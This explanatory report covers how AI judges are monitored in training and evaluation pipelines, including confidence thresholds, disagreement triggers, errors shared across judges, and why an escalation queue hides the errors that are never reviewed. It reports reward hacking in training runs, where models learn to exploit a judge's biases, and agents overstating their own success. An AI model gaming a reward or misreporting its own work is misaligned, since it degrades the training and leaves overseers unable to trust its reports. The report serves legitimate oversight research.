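The correction doesn't always favour the judge. On JudgeBench, the same check supported GPT-6's verdict on 57 of the 69 pairs where GPT-6 and JEV disagreed, and JEV's on one, so JEV's failures there are real. The check covered only 183 items, mostly ones that at least one judge had apparently got wrong, so it can't give a corrected error rate for every benchmark in the study.

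### Where confidence stops tracking accuracy

Averages hide the cases that worry critics most, in which a judge repeatedly makes the same kind of error with high confidence. Writing style causes some of these errors. RM-Bench, another dataset that Li and colleagues used, has a good and a bad answer to each prompt, written in plainer and more elaborate styles. Among pairs where JEV's confidence was at least 0.9, it was wrong on 1.5% when the good answer was more elaborate and 7.9% when the bad answer was more elaborate.

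The errors are concentrated just above the threshold. On the misleading pairs, where the bad answer is more elaborate, JEV was wrong on 26 of the 151 verdicts (17%) it gave with a confidence between 0.90 and 0.95. A calibrated judge would be wrong on 5 to 10%. On pairs written in the same style, JEV's error rate in that range was 5%. Above 0.99, only 5 of its 354 verdicts on the misleading pairs were wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would therefore let few errors through, but it would escalate 76% of the misleading pairs.

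On the misleading pairs, about one in thirteen of the JEV labels that were not escalated was wrong, and all of those wrong labels favoured the more elaborate answer. These errors, made with confidence above 0.9, were only about a sixth of JEV's errors on the misleading pairs, because it made many at every level of confidence. Measured by the share of errors not escalated, the threshold therefore works as well on these pairs as on ordinary ones, even though it leaves these wrong labels in place.

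The standard reward-model formula helps to explain why a bias produces confident errors. Suppose a judge overrates some feature by b points, and the answer that has the feature is really worse by d points. The judge then prefers the worse answer with confidence

q = 1 / (1 + e^−(b − d)).

With τ at 0.80, the rule keeps this verdict whenever b − d is at least ln 4, or about 1.4. If the answers are almost equal in quality, the judge's confidence should be close to 50% and the case should go to a person, but a bias of 2 points produces an 88% verdict for the wrong answer. JEV's inner workings are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether it scores answers this way, but any judge that adds up the merits of an answer will behave similarly.

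Confidence did not help identify errors on a set of 200 general prose responses, which the judge had to check for hallucinations (invented claims) without a reference text. JEV agreed with the human labels on 53.5% of them, GPT-4.1 mini on 54% and GPT-5.4 on 56%, which is close to guessing, yet their average confidence was 0.91, 0.94 and 0.96. JEV's AUROC was 0.498, so at any threshold the share of its errors that are never escalated is about the same as the share of all items that are never escalated. The sample is small and some of the labels may be faulty, like others in HaluEval, but much of what language models write is also open-ended prose with no reference text to check it against.

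An easy way to detect some confident errors is to show an AI judge the same two answers in the opposite order. If its preference changes, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. JEV's preference changed on 95 of 1,850 pairs, only 3 of them at a confidence of 0.9 or more. But 52% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's reversals and 70% of those by Qwen3.5, an open model, were at that level of confidence. Averaging the two orders pulls the confidence on such pairs towards 0.5, so the rule escalates them. Averaging raised the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.91 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.69 to 0.83 for Qwen3.5, but did nothing useful for JEV. It also can't help with a bias towards elaborate answers, because that bias favours the same answer in both orders.

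### Thresholds that work on one kind of task and fail on another

Li and colleagues also measured how much a threshold fitted to a mix of tasks can reduce accuracy on one of them, with GPT-5.6 as the second judge. They chose τ using 96 labelled pairs, 64 from RewardBench and 32 from the harder JudgeBench, which gave a value of 0.70. The pipeline was slightly more accurate than GPT-5.6 alone on new RewardBench pairs but 4.8 points less accurate on new JudgeBench pairs, because it escalated only 28.5% of the JudgeBench pairs and accepted JEV's mistakes on many of the rest.

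Part of the problem was the procedure, which picked the most permissive threshold that appeared to lose no more than two points compared with the stronger judge. In simulations with GPT-6 as the second judge, this method lost more than two points in 40 to 50% of trials, however many labels it used. Requiring that even a pessimistic estimate of the loss stay within two points cut the failure rate to about 5% with roughly 100 labels. Fitting a separate threshold for each benchmark cut it to below 1%. The new items in these simulations came from the same pool as the labelled ones, so a developer whose material changes over time should expect worse results.

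Recalibrating the judge has the same weakness. When Li and colleagues rescaled JEV's probabilities to fit a small labelled sample, the best correction made JEV more confident on RewardBench and much less confident on HaluEval. On new items, the rescaled probabilities fitted better than the originals for HaluEval but worse for both sets of preference pairs.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) tested how eight language models decide whether to act on their own prediction or escalate it. Some models overestimated their accuracy and others underestimated it, and the same model could err in different directions in different domains, so the direction of the mistake is hard to predict. An underconfident judge wastes reviewers' time, while an overconfident one fails to escalate some of its errors, so a developer can't apply one safety margin to every model. But after training on worked examples of the decision,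 a model escalated almost optimally, even in domains absent from its training.

Overconfidence is particularly bad in software. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked AI agents to estimate the chance that they had completed a task. A Gemini agent's estimates averaged 77%, but it succeeded only 22% of the time. Asking agents to look for bugs in the work tended to give the best calibration, but they remained overconfident. These agents were estimating their own success, and a judge that assesses someone else's code might do better. Rescaling the estimates could also correct the average gap between estimated and actual success, given labelled examples of the same kind of work.

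### Why training makes kept errors more serious

If the judge wrongly approves 3% of a model's answers in a one-off evaluation, the score is about three points too high and stays that way. In training, a wrongly approved answer earns the same reward as a good one, so the model becomes more likely to write similar answers, and the judge may approve those too. Escalation removes many of the mistakes the judge is unsure about before this happens, so the AI errors that remain in the training labels are mostly confident ones.

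The damage confident errors do depends on whether they are random or systematic. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automated rewards, calls an error random if its likelihood depends only on whether the answer is right, and not on anything else about the question or the answer. It calls an error systematic if its likelihood also depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format.

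The arithmetic for random errors is reassuring. Let the judge give a reward of 1 or 0. It rewards a wrong answer with probability ρ⁺ and rejects a right one with probability ρ⁻. A right answer then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. In a common training method, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average, so that only the difference matters:

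J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

If the judge rewards 10% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones, J is 0.85. The training signal is 15% weaker than with a perfect judge, but it still favours right answers, and more data can make up for the loss.

That calculation fails for systematic errors, because a wrong answer with the property that triggers the error can earn as much reward as a correct one every time. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a model can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one. Training reinforces the property only if the model produces it often enough, so a confident error about an oddity that the model almost never writes may do no harm.

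In controlled experiments, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) made the checker consistently misjudge outputs with a particular property. Depending on the type of error, training took longer, levelled off early or broke down. Two judges with the same overall error rate can therefore have very different effects on the model they train, and the same must be true of two thresholds that leave the same number of errors unescalated.

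*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AI judge's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, a bias term (such as a preference for long or flattering answers) and random noise. Averaging many judgments shrinks the noise but not the bias. If the noise in one judgment has a standard deviation of 1 point, the noise in the average of 100 independent judgments has a standard deviation of 0.1. A bias of 0.2 points stays at 0.2, which is then larger than the noise. In the paper's terms, reward hacking occurs when training increases the bias term while true quality stays flat or falls.

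A small calculation shows how this changes the judge's errors. Developers usually train a model to score highly while penalising it for moving too far from the starting model. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose that of every 100 answers from the starting model, 60 are good and approved by the judge, 38 are bad and rejected, and 2 are bad but approved. Let approved answers score 1, rejected answers score 0, and β equal 1/3. After training, about 94 answers in 100 are good, 3 are bad and rejected, and 3 are bad but approved.

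The model has improved a great deal, but the judge now misses one bad answer in two, up from one in twenty. If the judge scores the wrongly approved answers slightly higher than the good ones, at 1.5, their share grows from 2 in 100 to nearly 13 in 100.

### Training runs in which wrong approvals became more common

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) observed such growth in real training runs. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, and an AI judge decided which of its criteria an answer met. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria the judge had newly begun to credit and showed them to a panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three rejected it.

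With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, 39% of the new credits on medical questions were wrong at the first check and 65% by the end. On science questions, the share rose from 63% to 75%. Before training, false credits made up only about 10% of the same judge's decisions on medical answers and 20% on science answers. These pre-training figures aren't directly comparable because they measure agreement with a majority of the panel across all criteria, but a developer who saw them would have had little warning of the errors that training would reinforce.

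Training increased the number of mistakes but barely changed their kind. The judge credited answers that met only part of a criterion, left the required point unstated or merely addressed the right topic, in much the same proportions throughout. This fits a model moving towards weaknesses the judge already had better than one discovering new ones.

With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, between 15% and 28% of new credits were wrong, depending on the subject and the stage of training, and the rate did not trend upward. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with this judge kept improving. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450.

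These results support the objection to escalation only indirectly. The judge gave plain yes-or-no decisions, so nobody knows how many of the wrong credits a confidence threshold would have sent to a person. The panel can also be wrong, and Mahmoud and colleagues treat it as a stronger reference rather than as the truth. GPT-4o-mini is also an old, weak judge by 2026 standards, though they point out that cheap judges remain common because strong ones cost much more to run.

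*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes the same pattern in a medical training run. The training judge's score and an independent score rose together until about step 240, when the independent score peaked at 31.2%. The judge's score kept climbing to 72%, but by step 600 the independent score had fallen below its peak. On science questions, the independent score fell 22 points from its peak. The early gains show that training with a flawed judge can improve a model considerably before the judge's errors start to make it worse.

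Even a judge that applies the rubric perfectly would wrongly approve some answers. Mahmoud and colleagues found that strong judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while strong judges without one preferred the answers from before training. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate and less concise, qualities the rubrics largely neglected. A judge can therefore be confident and correct about every criterion and still approve an answer that is worse overall. Its confidence is about whether the answer meets those criteria, so both low and high thresholds will miss the problem.

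A developer measuring how many confident errors a pipeline keeps therefore needs to choose carefully which outputs to measure. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the result of training depends much more on the reward's accuracy among the highest-scoring answers than on its average accuracy. Those answers are rare at the start of training but become common by the end. They also tend to win comparisons by a wide margin, which in a reward model means high confidence. A check of P(wrong | q ≥ τ) on the starting model's outputs mostly covers answers that the trained model will no longer write, so the developer has to repeat it during training with fresh outputs and labels that don't come from the judge.

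## Disagreement as a trigger, and errors that AI judges share

A confidence threshold misses errors that a judge is sure about, but a disagreement trigger can catch them if a second judge gives a different verdict. It catches fewer errors when the judges make mistakes on the same items. Recent tests show that AI judges often do this, especially where one of them is very confident.

### Why a second judge can help

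*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) argues for using a second model to check the first model's answer. The method gives the answer to the second model and measures the probability that model assigns to the text. A low probability flags a likely error, and the second model doesn't have to write anything.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a system that runs many models on the same tasks. The team first caught a wrong translation that the system had silently accepted when a second model, which they were trying for cost reasons, gave a different result. The paper treats disagreement as strong evidence that an item deserves a look, but agreement as only weak evidence that an answer is correct, because models share training data.

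A slightly altered copy of the same model is a poor second judge. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compared copies of a small model that stored its numbers at different levels of precision. Adding disagreement between the copies to the 8-bit copy's own uncertainty only slightly improved prediction of that copy's errors. When the other copy used 3 bits, one measure of disagreement predicted the errors worse than chance (AUROC 0.41). The 3-bit copy answered almost at random, so it differed most from the 8-bit copy where the 8-bit copy was confident.

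### Three judges that are each wrong one time in ten

Suppose three judges each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly on 10% of items, and the pipeline skips human review only when all three agree. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of items. Because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, the judges agree on these items and the errors never reach a person.

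If B and C each repeat 60% of A's errors, all three are wrong on 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 3.6% of items. The table's figures hold if B and C each still have an overall error rate of 10%, and if their errors are independent of each other once A's verdict is known.

| | Independent errors | A's errors repeated 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All three judges wrong | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| Share of A's errors that raise no dispute | 1% | 36% |
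| Items escalated | 27% | 14% |
| Error rate among kept items | 0.14% | 4.2% |

The queue shrinks by almost half while the number of hidden errors grows 36-fold. A developer who looked only at the judges' disagreement rate might think the judges had become more reliable.

The usual measure of this overlap is the error correlation, ρ. It is 0 when two judges' errors coincide only as often as chance would predict, and 1 when they always fall on the same items. If both judges have error rate p, then

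P(B wrong | A wrong) = p + ρ(1 − p).

With p at 10%, a repeat rate of 60% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56.

### How often real judges are wrong together

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured that same average correlation among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. The three judges compared 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, and each was right on 91–93% of them. When one was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times as often as expected if their errors were independent.

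Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem. Across six frontier judges, the average correlation was 0.42 between judges from different companies and 0.40 among the three Gemini models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found something similar with older models, where the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

In Kohli's study, nine judges from seven model families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority verdict of 100 people. All nine agreed on 319 items, so a disagreement trigger would not have escalated them, but the judges were wrong on 29 of these, or 9.1%. If their errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%.

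The other 681 items contained about 90% of the errors that a majority vote of the nine judges would have made. A disagreement trigger would therefore have sent most of the errors to people, but it would also have sent them 68% of all items. A random sample of that size would have contained about 68% of the errors. Many of these items also divided people, and at least 80% of the human annotators agreed on only 179 of them. The judges would probably disagree less often on clearer material.

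Adding more judges soon stops helping. For k judges with average error correlation ρ, statisticians define the effective number of votes as

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives 2.2 effective votes, meaning that their average error rate is as noisy an estimate as one from 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the number of effective votes above about 2.6. Having the judges reason step by step raised the correlation slightly, to 0.46. But the formula describes noise in an average, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

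Judges may also make the same errors because some items are hard for everyone. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard each item was for a group of weaker models, and the correlation between frontier judges barely changed. When they instead measured difficulty by how the other frontier judges did, the correlation fell from about 0.47 to 0.28 on RewardBench. This suggests that some of the overlap comes from items that are hard for frontier models specifically. Disagreement won't reveal a shared error whatever its cause, but a developer who knows the cause can look for a judge that handles those items better.

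### Better judges share more of their errors

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a separate set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company or of similar size. They were also more similar between more accurate models, even after the team accounted for company and size.

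Models from different companies aren't necessarily different. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with another measure. Their score is 0 when two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 when they agree completely. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. In a separate test, AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the team controlled for accuracy. Goel and colleagues note that they have shown a correlation, and that testing for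 a cause would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

Both studies used models that are now old, but Hossain and colleagues' results suggest the pattern has continued. Their small open-weight judges had an average error correlation of 0.20, well below the 0.56 for GPT, Claude and Grok.

But better judges make fewer errors, so a higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean more hidden errors. Two of the small judges, each wrong on about 34% of RewardBench pairs, would be wrong together on about 16%, compared with about 5% for two of the frontier judges. A developer who upgraded both judges would leave a larger share of each judge's errors undisputed, but the kept data would contain about a third as many wrong labels.

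That improvement disappeared on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons. GPT, Claude and Grok were right on only 71% of 300 pairs there, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. Two of them would agree on the wrong answer for about a fifth of the pairs, roughly as often as two of the small judges. These figures are calculated from averages in the study, and some of the apparent errors may be reasonable differences of opinion about safety.

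### The most confident errors are the most widely shared

Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether a second judge catches the errors that a confidence threshold misses, which overall error correlations don't show. They used 5,003 judgments from nine panels, or sets of items, drawn from seven benchmarks with human ratings. Each judgment applied one criterion to one piece of work, such as a chemistry answer, a learner's essay or a chatbot's reply to a health question.

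They compared JEV with three inexpensive language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Unlike JEV, these models reason before giving a verdict and write an explanation, which gave some hope that their mistakes would differ from JEV's.

Rao and Callison-Burch took JEV's 12 most confident errors on each of the seven panels that used graded scales, 84 in total. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these items, and 242 (96.0%) repeated JEV's wrong answer. All three repeated it on 76 of the items, so escalating every item on which any of the four judges disagreed would have sent only the other eight to human reviewers.

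Independent errors would have produced repeats in 50.3% of the verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch estimated this rate from how often each model made the same mistake on other items. For example, if people gave an essay a 2 for grammar and JEV gave it a 1, the expected rate was how often the language model gave a 1 to other essays that people had marked 2 for grammar. The figure is high partly because most of the judges were stricter than the human raters, but shared strictness alone can't explain the other 46 percentage points.

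Rao and Callison-Burch later added a second model of JEV's type, Perplexity's Decider. The language models repeated its most confident errors in 86.5% of verdicts, compared with 47.9% expected. The exception was learner essays, where they repeated its errors slightly less often than expected. All 36 verdicts on those essays were still wrong, but 20 of them gave an even lower grade than the Decider had. Two judges can give different wrong grades, so a disagreement trigger would catch some of these cases.

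The more confident JEV was in its wrong answers, the more often the language models made the same errors. The table shows the share of language-model verdicts that matched JEV's wrong answer on four of the panels and, in brackets, the share expected if the errors were independent.

| Material | JEV confidence 0.25–0.5 | 0.5–0.75 | 0.75–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner essays | 56% (49%) | 64% (56%) | 81% (64%) |
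| Assistant replies | 45% (22%) | 66% (27%) | 89% (41%) |
| Long answers to questions | 52% (28%) | 67% (32%) | 93% (43%) |
| Replies in conversations about facts | 48% (35%) | 66% (37%) | 87% (34%) |

On all seven panels, the gap between the observed and expected shares was widest in the highest confidence band. The errors that pass a confidence threshold are the ones that other judges are most likely to repeat, so a developer who adds a disagreement trigger will catch fewer extra errors than the average correlation suggests.

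More expensive judges didn't change this much. The repeat rate for JEV's most confident errors was 94.8% with higher-priced models from the same three companies, and 97.2% with the original models set to reason at greater length. Sending JEV's doubtful verdicts to one of the inexpensive models saved money on most panels, but even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, the combination was never more than 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge.

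A serious caveat to the 96.0% figure is that many of the errors may not be clear-cut mistakes. In the six of seven panels that had several human raters per item, the raters disagreed with each other on 62 of JEV's 72 confident errors. When two people give an essay a 1 and a 2, the study rounds the average up to 2 and counts a judge that answers 1 as wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch also suspect that the raters followed conventions missing from the rubrics the judges saw. Judges reading the same incomplete instructions could easily give the same answer.

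The health panel is better evidence of real shared errors. Rao and Callison-Burch separately selected 12 of JEV's confident errors on that panel, and the physicians who rated the replies had been unanimous on 11. The language models still repeated JEV's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with 10 expected. The physicians were unanimous on all 12 errors sampled from the Decider, and the models repeated its answer in 16 of 36 verdicts, compared with about nine expected. Twelve errors per judge are too few for a precise rate, but they show that several AI judges can confidently agree on an answer that every physician rejected.

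Sometimes the judges may be right and the label wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a small comparison of GPT-4.1 and Claude models in which every model chose D on a science question whose answer key gives B. The models could share a misconception, or the question could be flawed, and someone would have to check the question to find out.

### Choosing the second judge

Using a weaker model as the second judge makes the two judges' errors less correlated but produces many pointless disputes. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the average error correlation between a frontier judge and a small open-weight judge was only 0.07. Suppose a developer's main judge is a frontier model that is wrong on about 8% of pairs. The approximate results below use the study's average figures for RewardBench.

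| Second judge | Pairs escalated | Main judge's errors reached | Disputes in which the main judge is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another frontier model | 6% | 36% | one in two |
| Small open-weight model | 35% | 55% | one in eight |

The small model exposes more of the main judge's errors, but reviewers spend most of their time on pairs the main judge got right. With few reviewers, the developer would do better to use the second frontier model, even though its errors overlap more with the main judge's.

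People are more independent second judges than AI models are. In the study by Shi and colleagues, errors correlated at 0.41 between human committees and an AI model, and at 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. A perfect router would reach 74.9% accuracy with the two AI models and 78.1–79.1% with people and one of the models, so people offered more corrections than a second model did. Disagreement with a person can only trigger escalation on items that a person has already labelled, so this advantage is mostly useful for checking samples, with reviewers who haven't seen the AI's answer.

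A developer can also give the second judge different information. All the judges in Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment read the same criteria, so they could all be misled by the same vague wording. A judge that runs the code or looks up the source may notice errors that a judge reading only the answer would miss. If both judges tend to prefer the first answer they see, showing them the answers in opposite orders can also make them disagree.

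### When people disagree with one another

Human raters can also agree on a wrong label. If three raters all find a polished but false legal answer convincing, a disagreement trigger won't escalate it. Kohli estimates that ten human labels provided 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the nine AI judges provided. But that estimate treats the majority view of the same pool of annotators as correct, so it can't detect a bias that most of them share. Detecting a shared bias requires evidence from outside the group, such as an expert's verdict or labels from raters with a different background.

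People may also disagree without anyone being mistaken. If two raters disagree about a child's dose of medicine, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree about whether a joke about religion is acceptable, both may have read it carefully but hold different values. A disagreement queue contains both kinds of dispute, and the votes alone don't show which is which.

AI signals do not reliably identify the items that divide people. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) tested a very cheap content-moderation model and found almost no relationship between its confidence and human disagreement, with a rank correlation of −0.04. The model was often most confident about sarcastic or coded comments that divided raters. Breaking the question into smaller ones and measuring the spread of the answers worked much better, with a correlation of 0.60. Disagreement among Kohli's nine AI judges was only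 loosely related to disagreement among people, with a correlation of 0.30.

Treating a difference in values as a mistake adds false certainty to the training data. Suppose 70 of 100 users prefer answer A and 30 prefer B. Under the standard reward-model formula, scoring A higher than B by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, reproduces that split. If a reviewer settles the dispute by labelling A as better, the data no longer records the preference of the other 30 users. The target for A becomes 100%, and training keeps widening A's lead.

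Averaging raters' labels is harmful when they disagree about a fact. If one of three raters misreads a medicine dose, the average gives the correct answer a target of only 67%. The developer should instead find the right dose and label that answer 100%.

A reviewer can often separate the two cases by asking what would settle the dispute. Disagreements about facts should go to someone with the relevant expertise and access to sources. For disagreements about values, the developer can record how opinions were divided, or apply a written policy and take responsibility for that choice. Asking the same raters again after some time also helps, since they are unlikely to repeat a careless mistake. But a changed answer can mean the rater never had a settled opinion, so the review form should let people say that neither answer is clearly better.

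## What reviewers cannot learn from an escalation queue

Confidence thresholds and disagreement triggers both leave some wrong verdicts among the items they don't escalate. These errors matter more because reviewers cannot estimate from their own work how many there are. The queue only shows how accurate the AI judge is on escalated items. It can also mislead reviewers about the judge and may shift their standards.

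### Two pipelines with the same queue

Suppose two pipelines each process 10,000 comparisons. Both accept the AI judge's verdict on 8,500 and send the same 1,500 to human reviewers, who find that the judge got 600 of them wrong. Among the accepted verdicts, 2% are wrong in pipeline A and 12% are wrong in pipeline B.

| | Pipeline A | Pipeline B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the queue | 600 | 600 |
| Errors among kept items | 170 | 1,020 |
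| Judge's overall accuracy | 92.3% | 83.8% |
| Wrong labels left if reviewers make no mistakes | 1.7% | 10.2% |

Pipeline B leaves six times as many wrong labels in the training data as pipeline A, but the reviewers in both do exactly the same work. They could not tell which pipeline they work for even if they read more carefully or kept better statistics on the queue.

If k is the share of items the pipeline keeps, the judge's overall error rate is

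e = k · e_kept + (1 − k) · e_queue.

The developer knows k from its logs, and the reviewers measure e_queue. Without further information, e_kept could be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall error rate in this example could be anywhere from 6% to 91%.

A developer can narrow that range by extrapolating. If reviewers find that the judge's error rate falls steadily as its confidence rises towards the threshold, the rate probably keeps falling above the threshold. This works for a well-calibrated judge but fails when confident errors have a different cause from uncertain ones, such as a bias towards elaborate answers. A queue that stops at a confidence of 0.80 contains no cases that would reveal this failure.

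The labelled sample that the developer used to set the threshold gives a direct estimate of e_kept, but the estimate goes out of date as training changes the outputs.

### Bail decisions and unconfirmed diagnoses

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) describe a similar difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A court can learn whether a defendant would fail to appear for trial only if it releases them on bail. An algorithm tested only on released defendants may therefore do much worse on those whom judges jailed.

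Their solution uses differences in leniency between human judges. If courts assign cases more or less at random, the most lenient judges release many defendants whom stricter judges would have jailed, and those outcomes are on record. A fixed confidence threshold provides no such variation, because reviewers never see any item above τ. Unlike the courts, though, the developer has the advantage of knowing exactly why each item went unreviewed. A bail judge may respond to something missing from the file, such as how the defendant behaved in court.

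Medical researchers call a related problem verification bias. Doctors often reserve a definitive check, such as a biopsy, for patients who test positive on a cheaper test. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and the cheaper test is positive for 80 of them and for 90 healthy people. Doctors biopsy all 170 patients who tested positive and a random tenth of the 830 who tested negative, which finds 2 of the 20 cases that the test missed. Among patients who had a biopsy, the test seems to have caught 80 of 82 cases, or 98%, but its true detection rate is 80%.

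*Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias* (Begg and Greenes, 1983) shows how to correct the estimate. Each biopsied patient who tested negative stands for ten patients who tested negative, so the 2 missed cases count as 20 and the corrected detection rate is 80%. The correction requires that the choice of whom to biopsy depended only on information in the records, and that at least some people who tested negative were biopsied.

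Human review in an escalation pipeline is like a biopsy given only to patients who test positive, where low confidence is the positive test and an AI error is the disease. Reviewers know only about the errors that the threshold escalated, so the threshold appears to catch 100% of errors. It actually catches 78% in pipeline A and 37% in pipeline B, and reweighting can't recover those figures from the queue because no kept item is reviewed.

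### A queue makes the AI look worse than it is

Reviewers who see only escalated judgments could get a badly mistaken impression of the AI judge's accuracy. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, the AI was right on 87.7% of the full set of sentences but only 60.5% of the escalated ones.

The AI did better than people overall, but people did better on the escalated sentences. A reviewer who had seen only the queue might therefore reasonably suggest sending people more of the work, but raising the threshold too far would have eliminated the gain over using the AI alone.

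Distrust learned from the queue could also affect later decisions. Suppose a reviewer who is right 80% of the time disagrees with the AI about an ordinary sentence. If there are two possible verdicts and the errors are independent, an AI with 87.7% accuracy is right in 64% of such disputes. A reviewer who assumes the 60.5% accuracy seen in the queue would put that chance at only 28% and overrule the AI, even though the AI is more likely to be right.

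The same reviewer may trust the escalation rule too much. Every error they know of came with low confidence, so the AI's high-confidence verdicts seem correct. A reviewer could therefore think the AI is often wrong and still see no need to check those verdicts.

There is some evidence that people generalise in this way from the errors they happen to see. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which inexperienced users gave up on potentially good prompts after a single failure. In another study it cites, AI systems were equally accurate, but people's impressions of their accuracy differed greatly depending on whether they saw false alarms or misses. Neither study involved an escalation queue.

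The same selection can mislead a team that revises its rubric. Suppose reviewers rewrite the AI judge's instructions to fix the problems they keep seeing, and the judge gets 40 more of the 280 escalated sentences right. If the new wording also turns 3% of the 1,638 verdicts kept without review from right to wrong, it adds about 49 errors. The judge then makes about nine more errors overall, but the reviewers see an improvement because they check only the escalated sentences.

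### Criteria that people discover by grading

A rubric can also lack a criterion because nobody has yet seen the fault it would describe. Shankar and colleagues observed nine practitioners using EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks of AI outputs. In the standard task, a language model had to pick out up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets and describe them. Participants graded outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen searched for checks, written as code or as prompts for an AI judge, that agreed with their grades.

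Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also worked out their criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them began by requiring every extracted entity to be a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most were. Another participant noticed that some outputs repeated a hashtag while others gave only the company name behind it, and had to decide whether that was acceptable, saying, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

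An escalation queue mainly shows reviewers outputs that are doubtful under the existing criteria. Suppose a judge scores medical answers for accuracy and tone, and the model being trained starts recommending one brand of painkiller whenever any brand would do. If the rubric doesn't mention brands, the judge can confidently approve all of these answers. No reviewer sees them, so nobody thinks to add a rule about brands, and the judge stays confident.

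The study was small, and participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool. A developer can also anticipate many criteria without seeing an example of each fault. But Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw. The researchers leave open how to choose a sample for grading that reflects a system's overall mix of successes and failures.

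Later work adds that people need to compare outputs across the whole range of quality. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) argues that a scoring rule has to capture what outputs with the same score share and how they differ from outputs with other scores. It also requires the rules together to account for every input, beyond "targeted subsets". An escalation queue is a targeted subset, and it may contain few examples of clearly good or clearly bad work.

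Standards can also change between rounds of review. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) collected human ratings of research ideas in two waves and fitted an AI evaluator to the first. People rated a control idea in both waves, so the researchers could measure how human standards had changed and correct for it when checking whether the AI's ideas had improved. A reviewer working through a queue rarely sees the same item twice, so if they reject more answers in June than in March, the answers may have got worse or the reviewer may have become stricter.

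### How the mix of cases shifts judgment

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for target objects in cluttered images. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners are also prone to this effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches at 10% and 50% prevalence among 60 people and attributed the misses mainly to lapses of attention.

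This effect favours escalation if reviewers are looking for AI errors. About 40% of the verdicts in the fact-checking queue were wrong, which is close to the 50% prevalence at which volunteers missed few targets. Anyone who reviews the items that were not escalated has the harder job of staying alert to rare errors.

Making people better at finding rare targets is difficult. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues tried in a later study. The only one that improved detection was adding bursts of trials with many targets and feedback on each answer, and it also produced more false alarms.

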